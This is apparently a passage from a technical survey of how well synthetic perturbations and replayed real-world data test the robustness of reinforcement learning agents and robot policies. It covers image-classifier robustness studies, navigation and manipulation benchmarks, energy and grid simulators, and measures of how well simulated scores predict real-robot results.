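Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, give a precise version of the first premise. They show that changing a simulator's parameters $p$ has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s; p)$ at the joints, where $s$ is the state. Training with domain randomisation covers the real robot only if some setting of $p$ gives

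$$\tau_{\text{DR}}(s; p) = \tau_{\text{gap}}(s)$$

where $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ is the extra torque that would make the simulator match reality. No setting will satisfy this if the simulator's equations leave out an effect, such as gears that respond differently depending on how they moved before.

Cha and colleagues' remedy, however, is also programmed. A small neural network, given new random weights in every episode, calculates the extra torque from the robot's state. They report that policies trained this way did better than existing methods in simulation and on a 100-kilogram humanoid. The first premise therefore applies more to short lists of parameters than to programmed perturbations in general.

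*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels. Across a wide range of settings, the specially trained agents were less robust to changes in brightness, blur, rotation and perspective. This shows that robustness can be specific to one kind of change. Because these test images were also generated by code, the result doesn't show how agents respond to real-world recordings.

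The main counterexample is *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), which trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. Without further training, the controller coped with mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and rushing water, none of which it had encountered before. Programmed variation in a simulator can evidently teach a robot to walk well enough for natural ground. But this controller relies on feedback from the robot's own body, so its success is little evidence of how well such training prepares a system for unfamiliar images.

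Batista and colleagues' experiments with a boat support the third premise. They tested its control policy under 14 kinds of disturbance, in matched simulations and field trials. The policy still controlled the boat well, and they traced the main loss of performance to an inaccurate model of how the thrusters respond to commands, rather than to the disturbances they had planned for.

But a programmed test can reveal such a weakness once someone thinks of it. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies for a four-legged robot, one of them trained to save energy. The other policy reached harder terrain in simulation but did no better on the real robot, so the simulated terrain ranking was misleading. Adding a single parameter to the simulation, a delay of 20 milliseconds, raised that policy's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47, while the energy-saving policy's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

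So the premises alone do not establish the conclusion. How weak the evidence is depends on how closely the two kinds of robustness are correlated, which researchers have measured most thoroughly in image recognition.

### Evidence from image classification

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They called a change natural if it used only unmodified pictures, as in a newly collected test set, and synthetic if it altered existing pictures with noise, blur, simulated fog or deliberate attacks.

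Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They first worked out the accuracy $\beta$ on the changed pictures that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with a given accuracy on the standard test. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

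Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one. Suppose classifier A falls from 80 to 75 per cent and classifier B falls from 90 to 76. If ordinary classifiers that start at 80 and 90 per cent fall to 68 and 79, A has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points and B has 76 − 79 = −3, although B is more accurate on both tests.

Among image classifiers trained for robustness or on extra data, effective robustness on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy on synthetically corrupted pictures, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Its correlation with resistance to deliberate attacks was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural changes, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective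 robustness of −0.23 points.

These figures do not rule out every synthetic test. Taori and colleagues point out that they averaged over many corruptions, and that brightness and blur predicted some natural changes better than other corruptions did. A newly collected test set also contains no fog or sensor noise, so there was little reason to expect noise resistance to help. On another collection, of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects, classifiers trained with two kinds of synthetic alteration had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

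More recent results are more favourable to synthetic tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how networks that label every pixel of a street scene score on digitally corrupted pictures and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
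| Average of 15 types | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Programmed frost predicted performance in real fog better than programmed fog did, so a realistic label is no guarantee of a useful test.

Agnihotri and colleagues used raw scores, which makes their 0.759 hard to compare with the 0.24. If accuracy on clear pictures correlated at 0.87 with each of the two scores, that alone would make the scores correlate at $0.87 \times 0.87 \approx 0.76$, even if robustness to synthetic changes were unrelated to robustness to real ones. The raw correlation can still help someone choose between finished networks, but it is much weaker evidence that a technique for resisting synthetic corruption will help in real weather.

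### From classifiers to agents

A classifier answers once per picture, whereas an agent's action affects what it sees next. If each step of a walk carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall, the robot completes 200 steps with a probability of

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so a small loss of accuracy can be ruinous. Feedback can also have the opposite effect. A robot that misjudges a distance in one blurred image can correct itself in the next, while a classifier gets no second look. And image classification has no counterpart to a heavier leg, because a classifier has no dynamics to perturb.

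The results for classifiers are therefore a reason for suspicion about agents, but not a measurement of them.

### The same agents under visual and physical changes: RobustNav

In *ROBUSTNAV*, an early direct comparison, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to move through simulated apartments. They then tested the agents in 15 unfamiliar apartments with seven visual and four dynamics corruptions, all programmed.

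In one task, the agent must reach a given point and has a sensor for its position and direction. In the other, it must find a type of object, such as a television, without that sensor. Each move takes it forward 25 centimetres or turns it by 30 degrees, and it must signal that it has arrived. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often a standard image classifier, of the type the agents used to process images, recognised pictures with the same corruption.

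| Corruption | Reach a point, camera | Reach a point, camera and depth sensor | Find an object, camera | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 69.8 |
| Motion blur | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 35.8 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 57.7 |
| Out of focus | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Speckle noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
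| Half the field of view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 45.4 |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 19.7 |
| Sideways drift | 95.7 | 93.4 | 29.7 | – |
| Random errors in each move | 94.7 | 96.7 | 30.9 | – |
| Constant error in each move | 92.8 | 93.4 | 31.5 | – |
| One turning direction fails | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 | – |

Motion blur made the classifier fail almost completely but hardly affected the agent that had to reach a point. Across the seven visual corruptions, the rank correlation between harm to the classifier and harm to this agent was only 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The classifier's results predicted the agent's poorly here, though seven corruptions is a small sample.

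The effects also depended on the task. Every visual corruption reduced the object-finding agent's success by about two thirds or more, while small movement errors barely affected it. The agent looking for a point probably needs its camera mainly to avoid obstacles, because another sensor locates its goal. A depth sensor removed most of the losses from visual corruption, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues had not corrupted that sensor.

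Breaking one turning direction changes which action is best. An agent that can't turn right by 30 degrees can reach the same heading by turning left 11 times, so many episodes remained solvable within the 300-step limit. The fixed policies seldom found such a solution, and better sensing did not help.

Visual and physical corruptions combined almost independently. Speckle noise and drift together should leave the point-seeking agent with

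$$98.8 \times \frac{67.4}{98.8} \times \frac{95.7}{98.8} \approx 65.3$$

per cent success, and it achieved 64.4. All six combinations that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested on this agent came within 4 points of the corresponding product. The visual distractors in the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, did far more damage together than separately. The drift and random errors were mild, however, and stronger ones might have interacted more.

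Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that agents collided with things more often under corruption, particularly when both kinds were present, and stayed farther from their targets. Object-finding agents often announced their arrival too early or failed to announce it. When the simulator ended the episode as soon as they were in range, their success rate rose by 7.1 points in clean conditions and by 13.9 points with an unfocused camera and drift.

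Data augmentation had mixed effects on the point-seeking agent. Training with cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised its success rate from 42.5 to 71.7 per cent when it had half the field of view, but lowered it from 33.6 to 23.9 per cent when the lens was dirty.

These figures do not show that visual changes are generally worse than physical ones. The visual corruptions with adjustable strength were set to their maximum, and there is no common scale for comparing a dirty lens with a 10-degree drift.

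### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have tested the same reinforcement learning agents with both recorded video and changed physics. The closest recent comparisons use large robot models that take images and a written instruction as input and are trained mainly on demonstrations. In simulation, these comparisons use only programmed perturbations.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 40 tasks with 22 perturbations at three strengths. On average, the models kept 55 per cent of their normal success when the images changed and 61 per cent when their actions were disturbed. They kept 70 per cent when objects had a different mass and friction, even though the strongest setting allowed anything from half to twice the normal values. Hiding part of the image did the most harm, leaving 33 per cent of their normal success.

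Models differed widely around these averages. With motion blur, one model kept 2 per cent of its normal success rate and another kept 69 per cent. Two models that succeeded in 95 per cent of normal episodes had success rates of 57 and 50 per cent across all the perturbations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changes in the robot's starting position and the camera's viewpoint hurt performance most. One model, RIPT-VLA, lost 7 points when the background changed and 61 when the robot started in a different position. Unlike a new background, a new starting position requires the robot to move differently.

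Unlike *LIBERO-MOR*, *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found disturbed actions the most harmful. Noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range cut the success rate of a model called π0 to 52 per cent, and 5 per cent noise cut it to zero. Guo and colleagues use learning theory to suggest that this happens because a model trained on fixed demonstrations has not practised recovering from mistakes. Its errors can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, whereas an agent that learned by interacting can keep them proportional to the length. If so, reinforcement learning agents might cope better with disturbed actions than these models do. The disagreement with *LIBERO-MOR* may also reflect the perturbation strengths each group chose.

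Guo and colleagues also examined whether protection against one kind of change helps with another. An existing method that removes irrelevant details from images raised success under visual perturbations by 4.0 points on average and under all others by 0.0. Their own training method did carry over in some cases. The table compares ordinary π0 with versions trained to resist only altered inputs or only altered actions, again by success rate in per cent:

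| Change in the test | Ordinary π0 | Trained for altered inputs | Trained for altered actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 90.8 | 40.8 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 89.2 | 63.2 |
| Constant error in actions | 23.0 | 37.0 | 44.9 |
| Random noise in actions | 31.4 | 31.9 | 36.3 |

Training agents to handle altered actions doubled their success when images had dead pixels but lowered it when images were shifted. Robustness to one kind of change sometimes extends to another, but not predictably enough for a tester to skip either.

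Guo and colleagues then tested their fully trained model on a real robot arm. They added a neon light and irrelevant objects, disturbed the motors' calibration and interfered with the signals sent to them. Trained on 25 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 92.5 per cent of disturbed trials on one task, compared with 37.5 per cent for ordinary π0. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 95 and 65 per cent. Training for programmed changes therefore helped with some physical ones, though the disturbances to the camera images were the same programmed ones used in simulation.

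*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also combines real and programmed perturbations. The researchers tested a real robot arm with programmed motion blur and with real dim lighting, adding programmed noise to the dim images. Their method for cleaning up the arm's observations raised its success rate from at most 10 per cent to between 75 and 95 per cent.

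## Recorded real-world data in the dynamics

Putting a driving video behind an Atari game changes what the agent sees but not how the game responds to its actions. At the end of their 2018 proposal, Zhang and colleagues noted that real motors and sensors are imperfect, so an action does not always have the same effect. They considered it an open question how to bring this kind of natural signal into a simulator.

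A recording contains only one course of events. Street video can still serve as a background because it does not depend on what the agent does. But a recording of a walking robot contains only what followed that robot's actions, and does not show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Benchmark designers have since partly solved this problem by using recorded data only for things the agent cannot influence, such as rain or electricity demand, and calculating the rest.

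### A state in two parts

Suppose an agent operates a dam on a lake. The water level depends on how much water the agent releases and how much flows in from the mountains. A simulator can calculate the effect of the release and read the inflow from old river records. The state then has a controllable part $x_t$, here the water level, and an exogenous part $\xi_t$, here the inflow:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t), \qquad \xi_{t+1} = d_{k+t+1}$$

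The function $f$ is the programmed physics, $d$ is the record, and $k$ marks the place in the record where the episode starts. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(x_{t+1}, \xi_{t+1} \mid x_t, \xi_t, a_t) = T(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, \xi_t)\; P(\xi_{t+1} \mid \xi_t)$$

A background video follows nearly the same rule, except that its $\xi_t$ does not appear in $T$ or in the reward. When recorded data is part of the dynamics, $\xi_t$ can appear in both, so an agent that ignores it may act badly.

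*Gym4ReaL*, a suite of six tasks by Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, includes such a dam on Lake Como in northern Italy. The simulated lake has a surface of 145.9 square kilometres. If 200 cubic metres flow in every second and the agent releases 100, the level rises in one day by

$$\frac{(200 - 100) \times 86{,}400}{145{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.06 \text{ metres}$$

With an inflow of 500 and the agent choosing the same release, the lake rises by 0.24 metres. The difference comes from the recorded inflow.

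This only partly answers the 2018 question. The inflow varies as a real river's does, but the flow through the sluice gates always follows the formula. The simulation leaves out wear, friction and faulty valves unless someone programs them in.

Exogenous inputs can also be synthetic. Salaorni and colleagues label five of their six tasks "partially controllable" because part of the state changes independently of the agent, but only the dam, home battery and currency market tasks replay historical data. The elevator task generates passenger arrivals with a random formula, and the water network task generates demand with a statistical model fitted to American households.

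### A battery on two days

A small example shows how a second recording can test something that a programmed change cannot. An agent trades electricity using a battery that starts empty, holds one unit and loses no energy. The hourly prices are 20, 30, 60 and 40, so the best schedule is to buy in hour 1 and sell in hour 3, for a profit of 40.

A tester could multiply every price by 1.2. This also multiplies the profit of every possible schedule by 1.2, so the best schedule stays the same and now earns 48. An agent that had memorised that schedule would pass. On another recorded day the prices are 60, 40, 20 and 30, and the memorised schedule loses 40 because it buys at 60 and sells at 20.

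An agent could also have the opposite weakness. Suppose it has learned to buy at 20 or less and sell as soon as the price reaches 30:

| Day | Prices | Best possible profit | Memorised schedule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded day | 20, 30, 60, 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| First day, prices × 1.2 | 24, 36, 72, 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Second recorded day | 60, 40, 20, 30 | 10 | −40 | 10 |

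The threshold rule makes the best possible profit on the second recorded day, but it never buys after the programmed change. A test on new recordings would not reveal this fault if their prices stayed in the familiar range, so programmed changes are still useful alongside recordings.

Prices in this example affect only the reward, because the battery charges the same way whatever electricity costs. In the home battery task from *Gym4ReaL*, recorded data also affect the dynamics. The outdoor temperature affects how quickly the battery ages, so in a hot year the agent loses storage capacity as well as money.

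### Dividing a record into training and test periods

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to five tasks in running a power system. The agent's action and the recorded data fully determine each transition. In one task, an agent controls 54 generators on a standard test network, deciding every half hour which should run and how much each should produce. The network is a textbook model, but the demand, wind and sunshine data come from British records.

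The two suites divide their records by date:

| Task | Main records | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Daily inflow and water demand at Lake Como | 52 years from 1946 | The next 13 years, to 2010 |
| Home battery | Hourly Italian electricity prices and solar output | Several years from 2015 | A later year |
| Currency trading | Euro–dollar exchange rate, minute by minute | 2019 and 2020 | 2022 |
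| Transmission grid | British demand, wind and solar power | April to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |

Testing on later dates resembles real use, because an operator always trains on past data. It is also stricter than testing on random days, since consecutive days often have similar weather and a random test day may closely match a neighboring day in the training set. The battery task also splits the household demand profiles, using 370 for training and 28 others for testing.

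Keeping the test years in order can also reveal a decline that an average hides. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents that have the same average return. One starts with the highest score and ends with the lowest as conditions drift away from those it was trained in.

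Two other suites address similar problems. *SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023) consists of five energy tasks, which Yeh listed in an interview with Caltech (2023) as charging electric vehicles, trading with a battery, scheduling data-centre jobs, running a thermal power plant and coordinating air conditioning in a building. *RL2Grid*, which Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues released in March 2025, concerns the transmission grid. According to Pan and colleagues, its agents change how the network is connected and adjust generator output.

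Computing time limits how many recorded periods and training runs a laboratory can test. Training and evaluating the baselines for a multi-agent extension of *RL2Grid* took about 120,000 processor hours. *PowerZooJax* runs the whole simulation on a graphics card, and one training run of 20 million steps on its transmission task took under nine minutes.

### Results on later years

In *Gym4ReaL*'s dam task, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, had a higher average return over the 13 test years than four simple baselines, including one that released water to match a moving average of past demand. It also avoided floods much more effectively. In the home battery task, PPO made more profit on average than fixed rules, but its results varied widely.

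Currency trading was much harder. Neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat the passive strategies of holding euros all day or betting against them all day, though both agents had steadier daily results. Three PPO agents that differed only in their random seed learned clearly different policies. Salaorni and colleagues chose the best version of each agent on data from 2021 and tested it on data from 2022, so the test results were not inflated by picking agents that happened to do well in 2022.

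Repeated training on the same data probably adds to the difficulty. An agent that decides every five minutes for ten hours a day makes about 62,000 decisions in two years of trading. Training lasted about 7 million steps, so the agent saw each recorded day more than a hundred times. Market data is so noisy that an agent can easily learn patterns from 2019 and 2020 that never recur.

*PowerZooJax* gives more detailed results under stress. For the transmission task, Pan and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with two rules. One rule starts the cheapest generators first, and the other keeps all of them running. PPO learned only to reduce cost, while PPO-Lagrangian also received penalties for overloaded lines and for having too little spare capacity. The last three columns give the share of half-hour steps with an overloaded line:

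| Method | Daily cost, January to March | Overloads, January to March | Overloads, line limits cut to 85% | Overloads, demand raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Cutting the line limits hardly changed any method's cost, and PPO's fell slightly, to £1.57 million. PPO's reward is the negative of the cost, so it would appear perfectly robust if robustness were measured by return, even though it now overloaded a line in almost half of all steps. Testers therefore have to report violations separately from the return in tasks with safety limits.

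Both stress tests are programmed changes to recorded data. Raising demand by 15 per cent keeps the shape of every recorded day, as multiplying the battery's prices did, but unlike the price change it is a real test, because the lines' capacity does not grow with demand. The only natural shift is from the training months to the test months. Pan and colleagues call the January-to-March test "in-distribution", although the agents never trained on data from those months. Their results table leaves out the training months, so it is unclear how much of PPO's 35.5 per cent comes from the change of season and how much from a policy that never learned to avoid overloads.

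In another task, twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share a local network and have to keep its voltage within a safe range. Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity, which could push the voltage too high. This stress test turned out not to be demanding, because the voltage never rose above its normal reference value with any method.

A more natural test would train on one recording and test on another. The data-centre task trains on computing jobs recorded at Google, and *PowerZooJax* also provides jobs from Microsoft's Azure and from Alibaba for testing. The three sets of jobs differ in ways that no single multiplier could reproduce, but the published scores for this task cover only the Google jobs.

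Replay also makes it easy to give an agent too much information, because the file already contains future values. The transmission agent receives the exact demand for the next two hours, and the data-centre agent receives the highest electricity price of the next six. Real forecasts contain errors, which tend to be largest in unusual conditions. In the home battery task in *Gym4ReaL*, the agent instead has to estimate current demand and solar output from the previous hour's values. It does know the current price in advance, which is realistic because electricity markets typically set prices a day ahead.

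### A recording cannot respond

Replaying recorded data assumes that the agent's actions would not have changed the exogenous part. This is effectively true for weather, since a thermostat does not change tomorrow's outdoor temperature and a dam does not change the rain upstream.

Prices are a doubtful case, because they depend on how much people buy and sell. Return to the battery's first day, with a purchase at 20 and a sale at 60. Now suppose that each unit the agent buys raises the price by 0.1 and each unit it sells lowers it by 0.1. Trading $q$ units then earns

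$$q(60 - 0.1q) - q(20 + 0.1q) = 40q - 0.2q^2$$

| Units traded | Profit with replayed prices | Profit if prices respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39.8 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 0 |

Replaying recorded data is accurate for a household but badly wrong for a large storage company. The company would also learn the wrong policy from it, because profit appears to grow without limit when it actually peaks at 100 units. Salaorni and colleagues acknowledge that their currency task leaves out the agent's effect on the market. They consider this a minor limitation because the euro–dollar market is so large, which is reasonable for a fixed position of 100,000 euros.

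*PowerZooJax* uses recorded prices in one task and calculates them in another. The data-centre agent buys electricity at recorded British prices, which a single site would barely affect. In the other task, five power companies submit bids, and the simulator calculates the price from those bids and recorded demand. The companies earn a total of about £6,900 a day if they all bid at cost, and about £598,000 if they all add the maximum permitted markup. Companies trained with reinforcement learning earned £395,000. Demand came from the same record in every case, so the differences were due entirely to the bids and the market's response to them. If the simulator had replayed recorded prices, the bids would not have affected the price.

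Traffic is the most serious case, because drivers respond to each other within a second or two. Suppose a simulator replays a recorded street and puts the agent in the place of one of the cars. The recorded driver kept a steady 15 metres per second, with another car following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The agent notices a pedestrian and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car behind continues as recorded, and the gap closes when

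$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times t^2 = 20, \qquad t = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8 \text{ seconds}$$

The simulator then registers a collision that an attentive human driver would have avoided by braking, and the agent loses reward for being careful.

Replay can also make driving too easy. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the gap still opens when the agent approaches too fast or doesn't signal. In both cases, the replay becomes less realistic the more the agent's driving differs from the original driver's. The footage shown behind the Atari games doesn't have this problem, because the cars in it are not part of the game.

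A designer can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that brake and give way in response to the agent. A program or learned model then determines how the traffic behaves, so the test is only as natural as that simulation. The bidding task makes a similar compromise by keeping the recorded demand and calculating the price. Designers have to give up some of the recorded data whenever part of the environment must respond to the agent.

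### Events missing from the record

Even where replay is harmless, a record may be too short to include the conditions that matter most. Suppose a severe flood has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. The probability that a record of $n$ years contains none is $0.95^n$:

| Length of record | Chance that it contains no such flood |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% |
| 13 years | 51% |
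| 52 years | 7% |

The 52 training years for Lake Como would probably include at least one such flood, but the 13 test years would have only about an even chance of including one. A single test year, as in the battery and trading tasks, provides almost no information about events this rare.

Longer training does not help, because it only repeats the recorded days. On the transmission task, 20 million half-hour steps amount to about 417,000 simulated days, but the training period from April to December has only 275, so the agent trains on each day about 1,500 times.

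Records from other places can supply some of the missing conditions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) uses the building task from *SustainGym*, where the weather varies by day and city. The study trained agents in one environment and used two others to choose the size of the uncertainty set, so a single climate did not determine how cautious the agents were. In the hardest test, which changed both climate and season, one family of its robust methods performed strongly and stably. But a building may one day face weather missing from every city's records, particularly as the climate changes.

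Generated data let designers choose how often extremes occur, but they also require someone to decide what an extreme looks like. In the water-network task from *Gym4ReaL*, training demand is by default 60 per cent normal, 35 per cent stressful and 5 per cent extreme.

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, studied how to generate weather for a simulated office building. An agent set the heating and cooling temperatures and earned reward for keeping occupants comfortable with little energy. The researchers started from recorded Arizona weather and shifted the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunlight. They then tested the agents in the Arizona weather and in five extreme settings, including a hot drought, a humid heatwave and a cold snap.

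Agents trained on shifts chosen at random within fixed limits did no better in the extreme settings than a simple rule-based controller, and did worse than PPO agents trained only on weather close to the Arizona record. Those PPO agents also scored 8 per cent higher in the Arizona weather itself. Jang and colleagues suspect that many of the random combinations were too unrealistic to be useful for training.

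Their own method looks for weather that the agent finds unfamiliar but that still resembles the record. The agent has a network that estimates future reward. The method switches off random parts of this network several times and measures how much the estimates vary. A large variance suggests that the agent is unsure what to expect. The method then chooses the shift $\delta$ by

$$\max_{\delta}\; \big[\, \mathrm{Var}(\delta) - \gamma\, \lVert \delta \rVert \,\big]$$

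where $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$ is this variance and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving away from the recorded weather. It also returns to earlier weather settings in which the agent's estimates had been most wrong.

Agents trained with this method scored 9 per cent higher than standard PPO in ordinary Arizona weather and 3 per cent higher over all six settings, so their average gain in the extreme settings must have been below 3 per cent. The number of days with uncomfortable temperatures fell by 15 per cent over the six settings, which matters more to the building's occupants than a small change in reward.

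The extreme weather in the tests was itself generated by shifting averages. Such a shift applies to the whole simulated year, whereas a real cold snap arrives suddenly and ends within days or weeks, and the building has to cope with both its start and its end. Testing the agents on recorded heatwaves and cold snaps that they had never trained on would show whether training on shifted weather prepares them for real extremes.

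## Whether a benchmark score predicts performance in the real world

Even a test on recorded heatwaves would use a simulated building. Only measurements in an actual building can show whether a high score in simulation means comfortable rooms.

A benchmark has predictive validity for a real system if policies that rank higher in the benchmark also rank higher on that system, and if perturbations that lower performance in one also lower it in the other. The 2018 Atari tasks have no obvious real system to check against. Simulated walking robots and robot arms do, but Yuan and colleagues, who built RL-ViGen, acknowledged that they had not tested on physical robots, and Freed and colleagues excluded physical robots from their evaluation of VIBES. Other groups have measured how well simulated results predict real ones, but for different kinds of tests, built from scanned rooms, photographed backgrounds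 or programmed changes.

### Measuring the agreement

Suppose a laboratory runs four policies on a real robot and in three simulators, with these invented success rates in per cent:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Policy B | 70 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Policy C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Policy D | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Pearson correlation** | – | **0.93** | **0.87** | **0.73** |
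| **Rank correlation** | – | **0.8** | **0.8** | **1.0** |
| **Mean maximum rank violation** | – | **0.05** | **0.10** | **0** |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when real scores $R_i$ are plotted against simulated scores $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

The mean is 40 in simulator 1 and 55 on the robot, so the numerator is $10 \times 25 + 20 \times 15 + 0 \times (-5) + (-30) \times (-35) = 1{,}600$. The denominator is $\sqrt{1{,}400 \times 2{,}100} \approx 1{,}715$, which gives a correlation of 0.93.

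Pearson correlation measures how closely scores fit a straight line, not whether they rank policies correctly. Simulator 3 puts all four policies in the right order but has the lowest Pearson correlation because three of its scores are bunched together. An ordinary rank correlation ignores how far apart the swapped policies are. It is 0.8 for both simulators 1 and 2, although simulator 1 swaps two policies that are 10 points apart on the robot and simulator 2 swaps two that are 20 points apart.

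Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. If the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, their violation $V_{ij}$ is the difference between their real scores, and otherwise it is zero. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages over all $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij}$$

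In simulator 1, A and B each have a violation of 0.10 and the other two have none, so the average is $(0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05$. In simulator 2, the average is 0.10.

Neither measure is enough for every practical purpose. Someone who only wants the best policy would do better with simulator 2, which ranks A first, than with simulator 1, which ranks B first. The rank violation can't exceed the spread of the real scores, so it is always small when the policies are about equally good. Any measure is weak evidence when there are few policies, because a random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six.

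For perturbations the arithmetic is the same, with the loss under each perturbation in place of each policy's score.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the link between benchmark scores and real-world performance for nine navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents had learned to drive to a given point in Habitat, a simulator that uses three-dimensional scans of real buildings. They differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training.

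The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned three arrangements. They then ran the same episodes on a wheeled robot in the room and on a virtual robot in the scans. The simulated images were therefore natural signal, recorded in the same room where the real robot drove.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy almost always succeeded in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also penalizes detours, had a correlation of 0.60, but the simulator still misordered 9 of the 36 pairs of policies.

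Much of the problem came from the simulator's physics. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and the agents had learned to exploit this to take shortcuts. The real robot stops on contact. In simulation, one agent trained with sliding scored 0.80 on the second measure, while an agent trained without it scored 0.64. On the real robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.59. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the simulated test, the scores became 0.44 and 0.58, which put the agents in the same order as on the real robot but exaggerated the gap.

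Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement errors, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second score, and left five pairs in the wrong order. The movement errors came from measurements of this type of robot, so it is surprising that the simulator predicted best without them. They suggest that the error model may not have matched conditions in their room.

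The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and room they used to report the result. But switching off sliding has a clear physical justification, so most of the gain may well hold for other policies.

### Simulated copies of real robot tasks

Li and colleagues studied robot arms. Their simulated tasks, called SIMPLER, copy tasks that other groups had already used on two real robots. All the policies had learned by imitating recordings of real robots, and none had trained in SIMPLER.

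To build the copies, the researchers pasted a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects, using the same kind of mask that Zhang and colleagues had used to put driving videos into Atari games. They also copied textures from photographs onto the simulated objects, recoloured the arm, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until the arm followed recorded movements.

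For six policies on the first robot, the agreement with real success rates was as follows:

| Task | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a drink can | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | 0.969 | 0.000 |

These correlations are high partly because the policies ranged from a fully trained model to one from the very beginning of training. Despite the high correlation, SIMPLER made a serious error in the second task. A policy called Octo-Base succeeded in 35 per cent of real attempts but only 4 per cent of simulated ones, so SIMPLER ranked it just below the barely trained model, which succeeded in 2 per cent of real attempts. Only three policies were tested on the second robot, and the correlation was 0.575 in a task that involved putting a carrot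 on a plate.

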